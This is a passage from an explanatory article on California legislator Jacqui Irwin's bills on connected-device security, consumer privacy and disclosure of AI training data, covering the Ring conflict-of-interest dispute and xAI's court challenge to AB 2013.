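Irwin favors the stricter reading. In 2022 she said she had deliberately written the password rule so that it would not be a safe harbor, a step that automatically protects a company from liability. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found the wording "arguably unclear". Under Irwin's reading, a device counts as meeting the general tests only if it already meets them and also has a suitable password, so the password rule has little effect.

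Graham also pointed out that most devices infected with Mirai were outside the United States, where California has no jurisdiction. Schneier expected the law to have a wider effect because companies would find it easier to sell one secure version of their software everywhere. That is plausible for a password screen, but manufacturers can also switch features on or off by market. Schneier called the law "a start" and considered shared passwords only one of dozens of bad practices.

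Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, wanted stronger rules. Its *AB 2392 Information privacy, connected devices (Irwin)* (2022) argued that a password alone could not make a device secure. The organization also wanted the law to cover devices that use other wireless systems, such as ZigBee, and to require security updates for a device's reasonable lifetime. Updates matter because researchers often discover weaknesses after a product goes on sale.

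These criticisms were responses to AB 2392, Irwin's 2022 bill meant to give manufacturers a clearer way to comply. A manufacturer could meet the general standard if its device satisfied federal labeling criteria, passed an outside check and carried a label. Irwin said consumers "aren't experts" and needed a simple sign that a device was secure. The Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers said lawmakers had rejected a similar approach in 2018.

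Consumer Reports considered the labeling option stronger than the password rule but opposed the bill unless Irwin amended it, partly because it relied on one dated federal document. No suitable labeling program yet existed in the United States, and committee staff warned that the bill's wording might make a label compulsory. The bill became law with clearer language, under which manufacturers "may elect" to use the labeling option, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

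Old devices remain a problem. In April 2026, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 898 (Weber Pierson)* warned that security risks rise sharply when manufacturers stop providing updates, and that buyers often don't get enough notice.

### AI and the state's cybersecurity center

In 2015, Irwin also proposed AB 739, which would have protected companies from lawsuits and prosecution if they shared anonymized information about cybersecurity threats and met certain conditions. The Assembly Judiciary Committee held the bill.

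Ten years later, AB 979 set stricter rules for a narrower group of companies. It requires the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the Office of Emergency Services, to draw on a similar federal document and write a "playbook" for sharing information about threats to AI systems. According to the California Assembly's *AB 979 (Irwin)* (2025), only companies that sell AI services to the state will have to disclose the threats and weaknesses they know about, and the playbook must let them do so confidentially.

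Newsom signed AB 979 on 3 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cal OES (2025). The bill originally required the playbook by July 2026, but the Senate postponed the deadline. The new deadline is 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on California Cybersecurity Integration Center* (2025).

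## Consumer privacy, the Ring dispute and the AI training data law

Irwin's cybersecurity laws gave agencies and manufacturers new duties, but her two main privacy bills of 2019 would have reduced businesses' duties under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a lobbying group of technology executives, backed her that year, but in 2024 both opposed her bill on AI training data.

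### The 2019 privacy amendments

Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate magnate, spent millions of dollars to put a privacy measure on the November 2018 ballot, then dropped it in return for the passage of the CCPA. Governor Brown signed the law on the understanding that the Legislature would keep revising it until it took effect on 1 January 2020, according to Courthouse News' *Efforts to Gut Consumer Privacy Act Largely Fail*. The law lets Californians find out what data a business has collected about them, tell the business to delete it and forbid its sale.

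These rights apply only to "personal information", so changing that definition changes what the whole law covers. The 2018 version covered anything that identifies, relates to or describes a particular consumer or household, is "capable of being associated with" one, or could reasonably be linked to one. Both of Irwin's bills altered this definition, and both were sponsored by a business coalition led by the Chamber, which in Sacramento means the coalition promoted them from outside the Legislature.

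AB 874 dealt with government records. The CCPA already excluded these records from personal information, but only if a business used them for a purpose compatible with the government's reason for keeping and releasing them. Irwin argued that a business could rarely know that reason. For example, if a homeowner objected to a real estate website publishing the record of a sale, it was "anyone's guess" whether the use was compatible.

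Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection largely agreed with Irwin in their analysis, *AB 874* (2019). Agencies cannot ask why someone wants a public record, so they release it for no particular purpose. Restricting what people then do with it could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The drawback of the change was that people could not use the CCPA to control information a business had taken from a public record. AB 874 passed unanimously and became law.

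AB 873 was much more contentious. Irwin's original version removed the phrase "capable of being associated with" and the word "household". She said almost any data could in theory be associated with someone. A shop might have to search its security footage for a customer who asked to see her data, even if it had never linked the footage to anyone's name. Irwin also warned that businesses might respond by gathering all their data in one place, which would make people easier to identify.

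Irwin objected to "household" because one member could obtain another's data. A roommate might learn from a grocery delivery service that someone had bought a pregnancy test, or an abusive spouse might get a partner's location. The risk was real, but it came from requests to see data, and taking households out of the definition would also have weakened the rights to delete household data and stop its sale. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 873* (2019) suggested that stricter checks on who was making a request could solve much of the problem.

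The third change concerned de-identified data, which no longer points to a particular person and so falls outside the CCPA. Irwin wanted a definition closer to one the Federal Trade Commission had published in 2012. A business would have to take reasonable measures to keep the data de-identified, publicly promise not to reverse the process, and contractually bind anyone who received the data. The CCPA's definition didn't require contracts, but it required specific internal safeguards that Irwin's version left out, including some against accidental release.

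The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and other groups opposed the bill in a joint letter to Irwin (Consumer Federation of America, *AB 873 Opposition Letter*, 2019). They argued that removing names from data often fails to hide people's identities. For example, AOL had released "anonymized" search queries, and others had traced some of them to individuals.

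Mactaggart's group, Californians for Consumer Privacy, opposed removing the phrase "capable of being associated with" but was willing to add "reasonably" before it. The bill included that wording by the time it passed the Assembly 73–0 on 22 May, according to *Where Are We Now?*, the law firm Akin Gump's review of that year's amendments.

In July the bill reached the Senate Judiciary Committee, chaired by Hannah-Beth Jackson, whose connected-device bill had become law alongside Irwin's a year earlier. Jackson offered amendments on when a business could refuse to delete data. One condition was that the business did not sell the data. Irwin rejected the amendments because she thought they would weaken her bill. She said the CCPA had to be workable for small businesses as well as "our Googles", and that if California got it wrong, Congress would override it. By then Mactaggart's group was neutral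 on the bill.

Jackson called AB 873 "a dangerous bill" and said it would let companies sell data that the law no longer protected. The bill failed on a 3–3 committee vote, and EFF welcomed the result. Irwin obtained permission for a second vote, but the bill never became law.

Part of its wording survived anyway. Five years later, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024) quotes a definition of personal information that includes the compromise phrase "reasonably capable of being associated with" and still covers households.

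### The Ring conflict-of-interest question

Irwin's husband, Jon Irwin, was then chief operating officer of Ring, which makes video doorbells. Amazon had bought the company in 2018 for about $1 billion. In September 2019, two months after the committee vote, critics called his job a conflict of interest after a Politico report.

Ring had a stake in the CCPA because its cameras record and store video from millions of homes. Chris Conley, a lawyer with the ACLU of Northern California, said AB 873 "certainly would have affected Ring" and would probably have limited how the CCPA applied to the company's data. Fight for the Future's *California Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin Sides with Amazon over Californians* (2019) called on Irwin to recuse herself or abstain from all votes on consumer privacy. The digital rights group was also campaigning against Ring's partnerships with more than 400 police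 departments, and said it was looking into filing an official complaint.

Irwin told Politico that the suggestion was "a little bit offensive" and that her work was "independent of any job or role my husband may have". According to The Week's *California lawmaker pushing to narrow landmark digital privacy law*, she said she was seeking a "reasonable compromise" that other states could follow. She also cited her training as a systems engineer. KQED's *The Legislature’s Top Expert on Tech is Taking on the Industry*, a 2024 profile by CalMatters, reports that as an engineer at Johns Hopkins, she troubleshot launches of the Navy's Trident II nuclear missiles.

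Her expertise explains why she worked on the subject, but it doesn't settle whether she should have voted. California's Political Reform Act can require officials to recuse themselves when a decision has a direct, material effect on their finances. Jay Wierenga, a spokesman for the Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the act, gave an example in *California State Lawmaker Has Possible Conflict of Interest Related to Privacy Act* (Karr, 2019). He said a dairy farmer in the Legislature may vote on rules for all dairies, because they affect hundreds of other farms too, but a bill aimed at three farms, including the lawmaker's, could be different.

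AB 873 looks more like the first case, because it would have changed the rules for every business under the CCPA. But Wierenga was speaking generally and said the answer could depend on the facts. Jessica Levinson, an ethics expert at Loyola Law School, saw "an enormously good argument" for a conflict when a legislator proposes a bill affecting a company in which a spouse has a financial interest.

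Wierenga said the commission had received no complaints about the matter as of mid-September 2019. The 2024 profile revisits the dispute and mentions no official finding against Irwin. By then her husband had left Amazon. She had reported that, in 2023, the family sold Amazon stock worth between $300,000 and $3 million and she acquired at least $60,000 in cryptocurrency, AI and semiconductor investments. Irwin declined to give a more precise figure for the stock and said the investments did not influence her decisions.

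Her wider relations with the technology industry were mixed. TechNet named her "Legislator of the Year" in 2017, and technology companies had given her campaigns at least $288,000 by 2024. Yet her votes had matched TechNet's positions only 28 percent of the time since 2015, according to the CalMatters database behind the KQED profile. That percentage weights every bill equally, so it is a poor guide to her votes on the few that mattered most to the industry. *Changing California's privacy law* (2019), published by the security software company Malwarebytes, found that the legislators who wrote that year's amendments had received money from Facebook, AT&T and Google, and also from committees representing real estate, construction trades and municipal workers.

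### AB 2013: how the training data bill changed

Irwin traced AB 2013, the 2024 AI training data law, to a meeting of the National Conference of State Legislatures, where a doctors' group discussed using AI to dispense medication. Companies did not have to disclose what data they had trained such systems on. She compared this to a drug trial that tested a medicine only on white suburban men. She said in the KQED profile that people "really should know" which group's data had trained an AI medical device.

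In her formal statement on the bill, Irwin argued more broadly that consumer confidence had not kept up with the industry's adoption of AI. She said information about training data would help people decide whether to trust a system, compare it with others or guard against its weaknesses. Hayley Tsukayama of EFF, which had fought Irwin's 2019 bill, likened the disclosures to a list of ingredients.

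Developers had become less willing to publish this information voluntarily. OpenAI withheld details of how it built the dataset for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee also pointed to LAION-5B, a widely used collection of images scraped from the internet. Stanford researchers had found 3,226 entries in it that they suspected were child sexual abuse material. Outsiders could examine that dataset because it was public, unlike a company's private data.

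Irwin introduced the bill in January 2024, and the committee heard it on 30 April. The Chamber and its allies said they would oppose it unless she amended it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024) sets out their main requests with staff's replies:

- **High-risk systems only.** The Chamber wanted to limit the bill to these and to clarify what counted as training. Staff suggested a clearer definition of training but did not recommend a limit based on risk.
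- **A narrower definition of "developer".** Staff called the existing one "broad, but not vague", since it covered anyone who produced or substantially modified an AI system.
- **An exemption for existing products.** Staff saw no reason to exempt products that Californians were already using. They did accept that companies might have no record of when they had first and last used an old dataset.
- **A ban on private lawsuits.** The bill had no enforcement provisions, and staff thought it unnecessary to rule out something it did not provide for. They expected enforcement under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

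The Chamber's Ronak Daylami argued that a developer's choice of data is itself a trade secret, an objection that later reached the courts. Staff partly agreed, reasoning that even if no single item on the bill's list was secret, a competitor could combine them to work out exactly what a company had used. The committee therefore proposed replacing the description of each dataset with a "high-level summary" of them all.

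The Chamber also doubted that buyers would learn much from disclosure, since a model trained on suitable data can still perform badly at a particular task. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, pointed out that most of the public, unlike engineers, could not use a highly technical disclosure, and that the bill did not set a readable format.

The bill became narrower as it moved through the Legislature:

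| | Before the April hearing | June 2024 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI in general | AI in general | Generative AI |
| Description of data | Each dataset separately | High-level summary | High-level summary |
| Exemptions | Security systems | Security systems, aircraft operation, and defense systems available only to federal bodies | Same as in June |
| Older systems | Covered | Covered, but for those released before 2025 developers could rely on information reasonably available to them | Covered if released since January 2022 |

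The privacy committee approved the bill 8–1, and the Assembly passed it 56–8 in May. After the bill was limited to generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, the Senate passed it 38–0 and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 75–0. Governor Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024.

This last change removed much of what had first concerned Irwin. A system that only predicts the right dose for a patient is not generative AI, so the law does not require its maker to publish anything. The law also does not cover software that only scores job applicants, although the California Labor Federation had supported the bill because of AI's role in hiring. Even the maker of a generative medical system does not have to disclose the age, sex or race of the patients in its data, which is the kind of information needed to answer Irwin's question about the drug trial.

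### What developers must publish

Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI available to Californians have had to post a summary on their websites, whether they charge for the system or not. They must update it when they release a new system or substantially change an old one. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, counts 12 required categories of information. They cover four broad subjects:

- **Origin:** who owns the datasets or where they came from, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when the collection took place.
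- **Content:** roughly how many data points there are and of what types, and whether they include personal information, aggregate consumer information or material under copyright, trademark or patent.
- **Use:** how the data serves the system's purpose, how the developer cleaned or changed it, and when the developer first used it.
- **Synthetic data:** whether the developer used artificial data generated to resemble real data.

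An illustrator might want to know whether xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained its chatbot Grok on one of her drawings. The summary could name a source where she had posted the drawing and show that the data was collected while the drawing was online. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the law does not require a searchable list of works, so the summary would not prove that xAI used the drawing. It would give her a lead, but she would have hardly any if the developer described its sources as "publicly available internet data".

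By mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies working to comply, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law. This is evidence that they are willing to comply, but it doesn't show how informative their summaries are. The law's term "high-level" leaves each company considerable freedom to decide how much detail to give.

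### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company asked the court to strike down the law permanently.

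The suit relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, so a compulsory disclosure can raise a free-speech question. The Fifth requires compensation when the government takes private property, which can include trade secrets. Irwin herself made a First Amendment argument in 2019, when she said the CCPA's limits on public records could be unconstitutional.

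CAIDP, which supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. This answers only part of xAI's claim, because a company can have a secret in how it selects and combines material that belongs to others. But the law requires only a summary. The more general that summary can lawfully be, the harder it is for xAI to show that publishing it would destroy a secret, though a very general summary would also do less for the consumers Irwin wanted to help.

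On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, according to PPC Land (2026). He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional, on free-speech or other grounds. The state's Department of Justice called the decision a "key win", according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Loring (2026), a lawyer at Jones Walker, read the decision more cautiously, noting that xAI had failed to meet the demanding standard for emergency relief but that the judge had not ruled the law constitutional.

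xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It described Bernal's decision as "flawed from top to bottom", as reported by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The state answered that the law served "an important governmental interest" in giving the public information, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

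Several outside groups filed briefs supporting California in July. The Knight Institute at Columbia University usually defends free speech against government restrictions, but in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) it argued that a few large companies control what the public can learn about AI systems and that transparency laws can loosen that control. A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups joined Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

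The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The appeal concerns only Bernal's refusal to temporarily block the law, so xAI could still pursue its constitutional claims in the lower court if California won.
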